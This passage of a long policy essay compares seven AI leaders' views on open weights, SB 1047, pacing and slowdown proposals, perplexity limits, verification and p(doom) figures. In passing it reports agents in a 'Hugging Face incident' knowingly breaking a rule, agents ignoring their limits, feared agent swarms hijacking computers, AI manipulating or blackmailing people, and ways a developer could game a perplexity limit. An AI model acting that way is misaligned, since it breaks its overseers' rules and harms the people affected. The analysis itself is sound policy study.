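Restricting openness is therefore dangerous in its own right, even when the people proposing it mean well.

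Amodei accepts the first premise and applies it to his own company. "I think the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves," he wrote in January 2026, admitting that this was awkward for a chief executive to say. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's CEO just warned everyone that the next big AI risk* describes his reasons, which include the companies' control of huge data centres and the best models. He also noted that some companies are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could manipulate. He ranks companies below governments as a risk because they lack a state's legitimacy and armed forces, and because much of what an AI autocracy would need is illegal for a company to build.

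Karpathy raised a personal version of the worry on the podcast No Priors in 2024. He expected people to use AI as an extra layer of their own minds, and adapted a cryptocurrency slogan into "not your weights, not your brain". Someone who rents that layer depends on a company that can change it or take it away. AISI makes a similar point about businesses, which can build on an open model knowing that its provider can't alter or discontinue it.

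Open weights are a strong defence against control of information but a fairly weak one against a seizure of power, because the weights are only part of what makes AI powerful. If a company with 100,000 chips and a university with 100 run the same model, the company can run a thousand times as many copies. Publishing the weights frees the university from depending on the company's product and protects its researchers from a supplier that quietly changes the answers. It would not help the university much in a contest with a private army of AI agents.

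Outsiders who have a model's weights can experiment on its internals, retrain it and publish what they find without asking anyone's permission. People who value scrutiny often compare open models with open-source software, but programmers can't read weights to spot a fault as they can with code. AISI says some safety research needs access to weights, including work by its own Model Transparency team. In Anthropic's hidden-flaw experiment, too, only the teams that could do more than talk to the model succeeded.

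That experiment supports access for researchers, which a company can grant without publishing anything. METR had such access, but Anthropic removed much of METR's best evidence before publication. A company that chooses its examiners and edits their evidence is not fully open to scrutiny. A law guaranteeing access to independent researchers would address most of the third premise without releasing the weights to everyone, and would probably work better than either secrecy or publication.

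### Regulatory capture and SB 1047

Ng relies mostly on the second premise. His "pull up the ladder" charge describes regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. This can happen without a conspiracy. If a compulsory test costs $10 million, it takes 0.1 per cent of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but 20 per cent of the budget of one that spends $50 million. The large company would gain an advantage from the test even if it supported it for purely unselfish reasons.

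California's SB 1047 made this a practical question in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue a developer whose negligence led to a catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

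Li opposed it in an opinion article that August. She argued that developers would hold back if they could be liable for what other people did with their models, and that the shutdown requirement would discourage them from publishing weights. She said universities would suffer most, because they depend on open models for research and teaching and can't afford to train large ones themselves. She wanted the government to give academics more computing power and data instead.

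Supporters of the bill could reply that almost no start-up or university would spend $100 million on training a model, and that by then the shutdown requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control. This answers the claim that the bill would have regulated academics directly, but it doesn't address Li's main worry, which was about the supply of open models. If Meta stopped publishing weights to avoid being sued, universities would lose access to them even though the law never mentioned universities. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody knows whether this would have happened.

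She objected to this bill, not to regulation as such. After the veto, Newsom asked her and other experts for advice, and the group she co-led recommended in 2025 that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers and that outsiders evaluate models. Ng had a more basic objection. He thinks lawmakers should regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone, since the same electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb. That approach works when an identifiable business sells the application, but it works badly when someone downloads the weights and uses them to design a virus at home.

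Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he explains that rules written before a danger takes shape can be burdensome and still miss the danger. He learned this from Anthropic's own safety policy, when requirements that turned out to matter very little threatened to take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort. In 2025 he supported laws that required only transparency. He now wants outside testing of models above a threshold of computing power, and a government power to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk, roughly as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He answers the charge of regulatory capture by saying that the threshold would exempt smaller developers.

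Amodei's critics don't believe that this is his motive. According to NDTV, Yann LeCun accused him in November 2026 of exaggerating the dangers to get open models banned and keep control of AI himself. Amodei had already told an interviewer that warning about risks "is not in our commercial interest", according to Fortune (2026). That isn't obviously true, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. But a rule's effect on competition depends on whom it covers and what it costs, and critics can check both without knowing his motive.

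Events in Washington have not matched Ng's charge. If closed developers had captured the rules, open models should have faced the heavier burden, but the Trump administration told developers in the summer of 2026 that it would leave open-weight models out of its voluntary safety tests, according to a Reuters report relayed in UDN's *開放權重AI模型 再成華府焦點*. In November, a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy was "strong support" for such models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

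Capture can also favour openness. Nvidia, which led the July letter, sells more chips when thousands of companies run their own models than when a few laboratories run them for everybody. In Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, Huang argues that the freedom to build with AI should not be "limited to a handful of companies". He may be right, but an exemption from testing can serve a large company's interests as well as a licence can. Ng's mechanism is sound, but he has applied it mainly to one side.

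### Who would restrain the government?

Giving a government the power to block model releases reduces the danger from openness but increases the danger from concentration. A small example came in June 2026, when a US export-control order led to the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5. The Next Web described it as the first such measure aimed at specific models rather than chips. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said that other companies' models already had the ability in question. About 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse it, partly because the people who lose access this way are the ones who obey the rules.

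Amodei wants to limit the power he would give the government. Officials could block a model only if it posed a danger involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research, and the law would guard against political favouritism. He would also ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, stop the government from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance, and have courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, oversee weapons that operate abroad. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's own. This right would be a form of open access that protects people against the state without requiring anyone to publish weights.

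His standards for companies are less detailed. He thinks they need more separation of power than ordinary businesses, and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one example. OpenAI's experience in 2023 is a reason to doubt such bodies until one has overruled a popular chief executive and prevailed.

Internationally, Amodei favours concentrating AI power among democracies. He wants them to share advanced chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, because he thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like a medieval army facing Marines from the Second World War. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports his condition, that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like the autocracies they oppose. If the coalition succeeded but a member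 government broke that condition and turned on its own citizens, no comparable power outside the coalition could resist it. He accepts that risk because he considers an autocracy with the strongest AI much worse. Someone who trusted democracies less, or expected AI to give a smaller military advantage, could reasonably disagree.

### What a four-month lag means

Both arguments depend on how far open models are behind the best closed ones. Publishing the weights of models that are far behind is fairly safe but does little to spread power, and both the danger and the spread of power increase as the gap narrows. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. AISI's July study put the gap in cybersecurity at four to seven months.

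| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

AISI based its range on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, in a simulated attack on a company's network, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it rests on fewer tests. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so neither model's result shows how it would do against a well-protected company.

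These estimates may understate the lag. Epoch also put the gap in general ability at 8 points on its index, or nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate for leading models. All the estimates compare open models with released closed models, but laboratories use stronger ones internally first. The open models had not yet matched the jump in cyber abilities that AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, and AISI warned that its results didn't show whether they would.

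Suppose the lag is four months, and the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months. If *L* is the lag and *D* the doubling time, the best closed model can complete tasks longer than the best open model's by a factor of

2^(*L* ÷ *D*)

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, and open models lag closed ones by four months, the closed model can handle tasks twice as long. When the closed model handles tasks that take a person 16 hours, the open one handles 8-hour tasks. A year later, the closed model handles 128-hour tasks and the open one 64-hour tasks. With a seven-month lag, the closed model's tasks are about 3.4 times as long. This assumes the lag on Epoch's index also applies to task length, which is only roughly right.

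For misuse, the lag in months matters more than the factor. If a closed model can do something in January, anyone, including criminals, can do it with an open model and no safeguards in May. Four months is long enough to repair a browser and may be long enough for a well-run bank to prepare, but it isn't long enough for every hospital with old computers. It is far too short to develop a vaccine and give it to a whole population. The lag therefore supports open weights in much of cybersecurity, if defenders use the time, but counts heavily against open weights in biology if models really can help someone build a pandemic virus.

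The danger of concentration depends more on how far rivals trail the leader in capability than on how many months they trail. A rival with models half as capable, by this measure, can still check a leading company's claims, compete for its customers and defend itself fairly well. But the gap stays at a factor of 2 only while progress keeps its present pace. If AI research sped up until task length doubled every month, a four-month lag would mean a factor of 16. Published weights would still make each dangerous ability available to everyone within four months, but they would no longer give anyone much protection against the leading laboratory.

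## Should frontier development be slowed?

If the earlier questions are cruxes, people's answers to them should predict who wants to slow AI down. Someone who expects very capable AI soon, thinks it may form goals of its own and doubts that engineers will align it in time ought to want more time. The case for slowing down is much weaker for anyone who firmly rejects one of those claims.

The prediction needs a refinement, because a large risk justifies a slowdown only if slowing down would reduce it. Let *R* be the probability of catastrophe at the present pace of development, and *f* the share of that probability that a slowdown would remove. The slowdown then lowers the risk by

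*R* × *f*

The four premises concern only *R*. *f* depends on whether researchers would use the time well, whether rivals would slow down too, and whether anyone could check. If a slowdown let a careless developer take the lead, *f* could be negative.

Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. If slowing down removed one fifth of that risk, the chance would fall by 5 percentage points. Ng estimates the risk of extinction at one in 10 million, so even a slowdown that removed all of it would gain almost nothing. Ng can therefore oppose a slowdown without any view about China, but Amodei has to show that it would remove enough risk to justify the delay. He thinks the world would lose a lot by waiting. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later.

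### Pacing, pauses, bans and delayed releases

People who talk about slowing AI down may have any of these policies in mind:

- A ban forbids development beyond some level, with no end date.
- A pause stops it for a limited time, as the open letter of 2023 requested.
- A delayed release keeps a finished model from customers, but its developer can go on using it.
- Pacing deliberately limits how fast the most capable models improve, while training continues.

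In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) compares pacing to flattening a curve. Development would go faster when security is good and slower when more acceleration would overwhelm society's institutions. He thinks a pause would be a blunder, because progress might later resume in worse circumstances. But he says nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack proposals nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

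Delaying a release is a poor substitute for slowing development if the worry is AI that builds better AI. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and Amodei wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. During such a delay, a company can still use the model to develop its successor. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei asked in June for the government to have the power to block releases. Unless the rules also covered internal use, a blocked model could continue to speed up research inside the laboratory.

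### Amodei's September proposal

Amodei rejected a slowdown in 2023 but had changed his mind by 12 September 2026, for two reasons. AI's growing role in its own development had made progress much faster since about the summer, and he saw the Hugging Face incident as a warning to every developer. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

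Amodei proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. They check that the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law.
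3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition here, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

He thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. That need not require a drastic slowdown. If models are two years from those levels at the present pace, halving the pace would add two years. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, so halving it would only return it to the pace of 2024 and most of 2025.

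It is less certain that the time would help. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He would use the time for better operations, interpretability, alignment research and testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But Pachocki doubts that researchers will find a satisfactory theory of generalisation soon without more powerful AI. If alignment depends on such a theory, two more years with today's models might achieve little. More time would still help with ordinary computer security and with faults that researchers can already study, such as agents ignoring their limits when given impossible tasks.

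### A speed limit on self-improvement

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out five elements for an American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The assessments before sale would cover the period when an unreleased model may already be helping to build the next one.

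To limit the speed of development, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on more capable models if the new model advances the frontier. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

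A fixed wait between models slows a fast development cycle proportionally much more than a slow one. Suppose each model helps build the next. If building a model takes 180 days, a 90-day wait makes the cycle 50 per cent longer. If AI cuts the building time to 10 days, the same wait makes the cycle ten times as long. Even if building took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year. A 14-day wait would allow about 26, so it would do little to slow development.

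In the simple model of self-improvement, doublings come faster and faster, so infinitely many could occur in a finite time. A minimum wait between generations would prevent that, provided each generation brought only a limited improvement. But the rule doesn't limit the size of each improvement, so one important discovery could still produce a sudden jump. Older models can also continue research during the wait.

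The exemption for safety work creates another difficulty because some research, such as work on making a model follow complicated instructions, may make it both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety work, and compares the 14-day rule to written instructions that a coding agent can ignore.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted the time to work on the model's alignment and make its weights more secure. He said that no incident prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. UA.News reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, was moving more than 100 other employees, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.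 Smaller experiments continued and will make up for part of the delay. Amodei wants to gain years, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year.

OpenAI slowed some of its own training in August to strengthen security, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI pede ‘cautela extrema’ com avanço acelerado da IA* (2026). Axios reported that this included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release. In his September essay, Pachocki promised that OpenAI would hold off on further scaling when necessary, even if it had to act alone. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* reported that he also hoped voluntary slowdowns would become more common until shared safety standards were in place.

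### Perplexity as a shared measure

On 22 November, Pachocki suggested a number to base such standards on. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, described the suggestion as partly a response to news that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, the same loss that appears in the scaling law. If a model gives the correct tokens in a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

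perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*)

Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and *e* raised to that power is 4, which is the perplexity. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of 1 would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty.

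The figures that OpenAI published are logarithms of perplexity, measured on the company's own code. The perplexities in this table assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
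| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Developers therefore can't use a low perplexity to predict what a new model will do, but they can take it as a reason to expect something they haven't tested for. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity that none of them will go below until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

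He thinks that as early as 2027, AI might bring discoveries about pretraining too quickly for alignment research to keep up. A perplexity limit would apply whether those discoveries came from people or AI systems. It would also limit gains from better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would not do.

However, a laboratory could respect the limit and still make its models far more capable by using more reinforcement learning, letting them reason for longer, or giving them better tools. Pachocki notes that reasoning in steps greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved when GPT-5.2 appeared, nearly three years after GPT-4. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that period, including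 a roughly sixtyfold rise in METR's time horizon.

Comparing laboratories is also difficult. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 96. If one developer splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60. If the limit prohibited average losses below 0.70, only the second model would break it. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this discrepancy, but the developers would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

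A developer could also cheat by making a capable model bad at predicting one common symbol. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that an extremely capable model need not use the letter Z. A model that wrongly expected never to see some common symbol would have terrible perplexity but could still do almost everything else. If the symbol made up 1 per cent of the tokens and the model gave it a probability of one in a billion, the average loss would rise by about 0.2. A model at 0.70 would then score about 0.91, the same as GPT-4. Larsen and his colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of pacing, and could be part of a larger set of rules.

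That seems right. The number would be useful as an alarm, because developers already measure it and publishing it reveals something real. If it were the only limit, developers would be pushed towards the kinds of progress it doesn't measure. Pachocki hasn't proposed a first value or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also didn't specify how to measure the safety milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

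A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman made a broader proposal, which UA.News describes as flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. This would cap ability, whereas Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly models improve. A cap makes more sense if there is some level of ability at which people could no longer control AI, since even slow progress would eventually reach it. But a cap requires a way to measure how far a system exceeds people, and a test can't measure that if the system gets a perfect score. Sutskever's suggestion of capping the strongest systems had the same problem.

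### Would rivals slow down too?

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead without slowing anyone else. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

This is a good argument against relying on voluntary restraint, and Amodei draws that conclusion himself. He wants a law that binds every leading developer, with voluntary standards until Congress passes one. On 4 September, a New York State Assembly document (2026) had already called on the laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify. The laboratories have so far agreed on much less. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", but,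 as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed, neither statement endorsed the whole plan.

China is a harder problem. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China kept its present pace, a delay of one or two years would erase that lead and probably put China ahead. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, had objected in August even to having a regulator test models. He said it would create queues and handicap the United States, because China would not adopt the same constraints, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

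Amodei replies that the United States can slow China by restricting exports of advanced chips, preventing the theft of models, and stopping unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially when measured by whether China could push the frontier much further itself. Catching up is easier when there is a stronger model to copy, so Chinese progress might slow if American progress did. The case for an American slowdown without China depends heavily on how much Chinese progress would slow, which is unclear.

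The New Indian Express assesses the plan with a mathematical model of a two-player race, which comes from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Each player's choice depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and the chance that the prize doesn't exist. There are four possible outcomes:

- Both players pause.
- Both race.
- Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
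- The leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up.

Amodei bases his plan on the last of these and would use chip controls to keep the laggard behind. In the model, the laggard gives up sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm. Cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. Giving Beijing evidence from incidents might therefore do more to produce an agreement than another export rule, although chip controls could still gain time by slowing the sprint.

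Neither the US nor the Chinese government currently wants an agreement to slow down. Trump rejected one, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But the two countries have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which they could use to share some of the evidence.

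### Could anyone check?

An agreement to slow development would achieve little if members could cheat undetected. Amodei cites the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet missiles, as a precedent for a speed limit. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance.

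Amodei proposes placing inspectors inside AI companies. METR's work at Anthropic shows that this can produce information outsiders would not otherwise get, but also that a company can restrict it. According to Kahn, Anthropic did not let METR assess how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. An evaluator would need that information to judge whether a company was using a slowdown for safety. Zvi also says the laboratories have not provided the full employee-like access they promised.

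The delayed pretraining run is a small example of the problem. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. But Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Outsiders still can't tell how much faster the company would otherwise have gone.

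Legally guaranteed access could solve much of this within the United States. It would not help in China unless Beijing accepted similar inspectors. In return, the American government would have to let foreign inspectors into its own laboratories.

### Who supports a slowdown?

Three of the seven have responded clearly to the proposal, much as their earlier answers would predict. Amodei takes all four premises seriously and wants to slow down. Hassabis, who gives even odds of AGI by 2030 and treats control as an open problem, endorsed the proposal's direction but said its details needed work. Ng considers the danger close to impossible. In his September interview with Bloomberg TV, he called the alarm a publicity wave meant to shape regulation and wanted companies to work on practical faults instead.

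Sutskever, Legg, Karpathy and Li don't appear to have taken public positions on pacing, so the prediction is untested for four of the seven. Sutskever and Legg ought to be sympathetic to slowing development, since both signed the 2023 statement on extinction and Legg's forecast for AGI is the earliest of the seven. The tenfold growth in computing power that Sutskever's company plans doesn't show that he is opposed, because Pachocki wants shared limits even though OpenAI is still training models. Karpathy's answers are mixed, because he worries about a gradual loss of control but predicted that AGI would take about a decade. Li's answers on goals and alignment aren't clear enough to support a prediction.

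The prediction fails for Amodei in 2023, when he signed the statement on extinction but rejected a slowdown because he thought the extra time would be useless. His view of the danger could not lead him to support a slowdown until his estimate of *f* changed.

It also doesn't distinguish people who want pacing from people who want something stronger. Zvi takes the danger at least as seriously as Amodei does and considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. One of Amodei's stated reasons against a pause is that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first, which would no longer apply in that case. He also cites AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, and those reasons would still apply.

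Someone who accepts all four premises could still oppose an American slowdown for fear that China would take the lead and be less careful. It is also possible to support pacing while rejecting the premise about goals. Leicht worries that AI is already moving too fast for public institutions, which could be overwhelmed even if every model did exactly what its user asked.

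## Where each of the seven stands on each question

People can support or oppose a slowdown for different reasons, so labels such as "doomer" and "sceptic" are a poor guide to what the seven believe. The table covers each question separately, with a clear statement and its date. "No clear statement" means a clear public position is hard to find, though the person may still have a view.

| | Scaling | Timing | Agency | Alignment | Openness against concentration |
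|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Helps, but something important is missing (November 2025) | 5 to 20 years (November 2025) | People might dislike what a single-minded agent did (November 2025) | Largely a problem of generalisation (November 2025) | Against open-sourcing AGI (March 2023) |
| Amodei | Scale matters far more than clever techniques (February 2026) | Even odds within one to three years (February 2026) | Some models may develop lasting, harmful aims (January 2026) | Possible with the right choices (November 2026) | Test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed (July 2026) |
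| Hassabis | One or two big innovations probably needed (January 2026) | About 2030, possibly 2029 (May 2026) | Self-improving agents will need strong safeguards (July 2026) | Solvable, given time (July 2026) | Same tests for open and closed frontier models (July 2026) |
| Legg | Fairly clear paths to fixing known gaps (2023) | Even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 (December 2025) | People decide how much autonomy to grant (2023) | Build in ethics, because containment would probably fail (2023) | No clear statement |
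| Karpathy | Several gaps, difficult but tractable (October 2025) | About a decade (October 2025) | People may gradually lose control of many competing systems (October 2025) | No clear statement | "Not your weights, not your brain" (2024) |
| Ng | Present recipes too manual to reach AGI (late 2025) | Decades (August 2026) | Under 0.1 per cent chance of a goal that involves wiping out humanity (December 2023) | Engineering problems to be solved (2026) | For open source, against rules that shut out rivals (December 2023) |
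| Li | New methods needed for spatial intelligence (November 2025) | No clear statement | No clear statement | No clear statement | Against a bill she thought would discourage open models (August 2024) |

### What each conclusion rests on

Sutskever's conclusion depends mostly on generalisation, which affects his answers on both scaling and alignment. A discovery about generalisation could make AI much more capable and, he hopes, easier to align.

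Of the seven, Amodei has come closest to saying which belief his position depends on. In his November essay, he wrote that he believes people can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". His conclusion therefore depends mostly on whether AI can be aligned. Zvi objects that Amodei asserts this belief without arguing for it, and that Anthropic's strategy can't be justified without it. Amodei didn't say what evidence would change his mind.

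Hassabis's concern is about timing. In July 2026, he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that he was confident people could deal with the technical risks, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space", which he said they weren't currently doing. With the same view of alignment, he would be much less worried if he expected AGI in 2060.

Legg's position depends on alignment, because he doubts that developers could contain a very powerful system if alignment failed. He also expects AGI early, which makes the problem more urgent. His clearest statements on alignment are from 2023, so this reading is the most dated of the seven.

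Karpathy worries that people will stop understanding what AI systems are doing, a concern that none of the five questions quite captures. According to Business Today, he wrote in October 2026 that people struggle to review the output of thousands of agents working together. Investigators were still doing "archeology" on the Hugging Face incident months afterwards. People could lose this understanding whether or not the agents have goals of their own.

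Ng relies most on his view of agency. His estimate of extinction risk covers a century and has no separate step for the arrival of general intelligence, so his doubts about scaling and timing do not lower it.

Openness is the only question on which Li has taken a firm position with policy consequences. She hasn't given an overall conclusion about loss of control, so we can't trace one to her position on any single question.

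### The probabilities they have stated

People often ask AI researchers for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to disaster. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, some people use the term to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The numbers alone therefore don't show whether two people agree.

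Ng has shown his working. His figure of one in 10 million comes from Ng's *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, dated December 2023, which multiplies three estimates for the next hundred years:

1. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and, deliberately or by accident, picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 0.1 per cent.
2. Other leading AI systems fail to identify and stop it: less than 1 per cent.
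3. It gains the ability to kill everyone, for example through access to nuclear weapons: less than 1 per cent.

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

Each estimate is an upper limit, so the result, one in 10 million, is too. Ng called the calculation a hypothetical illustration of a method and admitted that some of his assumptions were debatable, so it would be unfair to treat the exact figure as his forecast. He did write, however, that he believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

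Ng thinks all three steps are very unlikely, and that the least likely is a system adopting a goal that involves wiping out humanity. His main reason was that current systems already know people want them to obey laws and avoid harm. The Hugging Face incident weakened that reason, because many of OpenAI's agents knew they were breaking a rule and did it anyway. It didn't show that any system would adopt such a goal, which is a much more extreme failure.

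Ng's estimate of the chance that other AI systems would fail to stop a rogue one has a different weakness. He needs to estimate that chance for a situation in which one leading system has already gone rogue. If the systems share training methods, as Amodei argues they do, whatever corrupted that system may have corrupted the others. The Hugging Face attack is poor evidence on this point because nearly all the agents were copies of one model, whereas Ng's estimate concerns different systems.

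If the chance of failing to stop the rogue system were 50 per cent instead of 1 per cent, Ng's total would rise fiftyfold, but only to one in 200,000. He would have to be badly wrong about at least two steps before his number came anywhere near Amodei's.

Ng's calculation also leaves out a system that escapes people's control without wanting to kill anyone, whereas Amodei's figures cover more than extinction. In June 2025, Axios' *What if they're right?* (2025) gave his range as 10 to 25 per cent. Axios' *There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly* (2025) reported that in September he said he hated the term p(doom), but put the chance of things going very badly at 25 per cent and of their going "really, really well" at 75 per cent. Those add up to 100 per cent and leave no room for a mediocre future, so he probably didn't intend them as a careful forecast.

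A year later, he objected to quoting such probabilities at all. According to NDTV, he told CNN that he used to quote them because they were an easy way to express himself. He still thought there was some chance of things going wrong, though "not all that high". But he said a figure like 10 per cent sounds like a roll of the dice, whereas the risk is very low if people take the right path and higher if they take the wrong one.

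We can write his point as a formula. Let *q* be the probability that people take the right path, *a* the chance of catastrophe on that path, and *b* the chance of catastrophe on the wrong one. The overall probability is

*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Suppose *a* is 2 per cent and *b* is 40 per cent. If *q*, the chance that people take the right path, is 60 per cent, the overall risk is about 17 per cent. If *q* is 90 per cent, the risk falls to about 6 per cent. Amodei is right that a single number hides the part that people can change, but anyone who knows *q*, *a* and *b* can still calculate that number. He describes the paths without giving probabilities for them, which makes his view harder to compare with anyone else's.

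People also disagree about which path is right. Amodei thinks going too slowly would raise the risk again, because the wrong people would end up in charge of the technology. Someone who wants a complete halt would say Amodei's preferred path is wrong.

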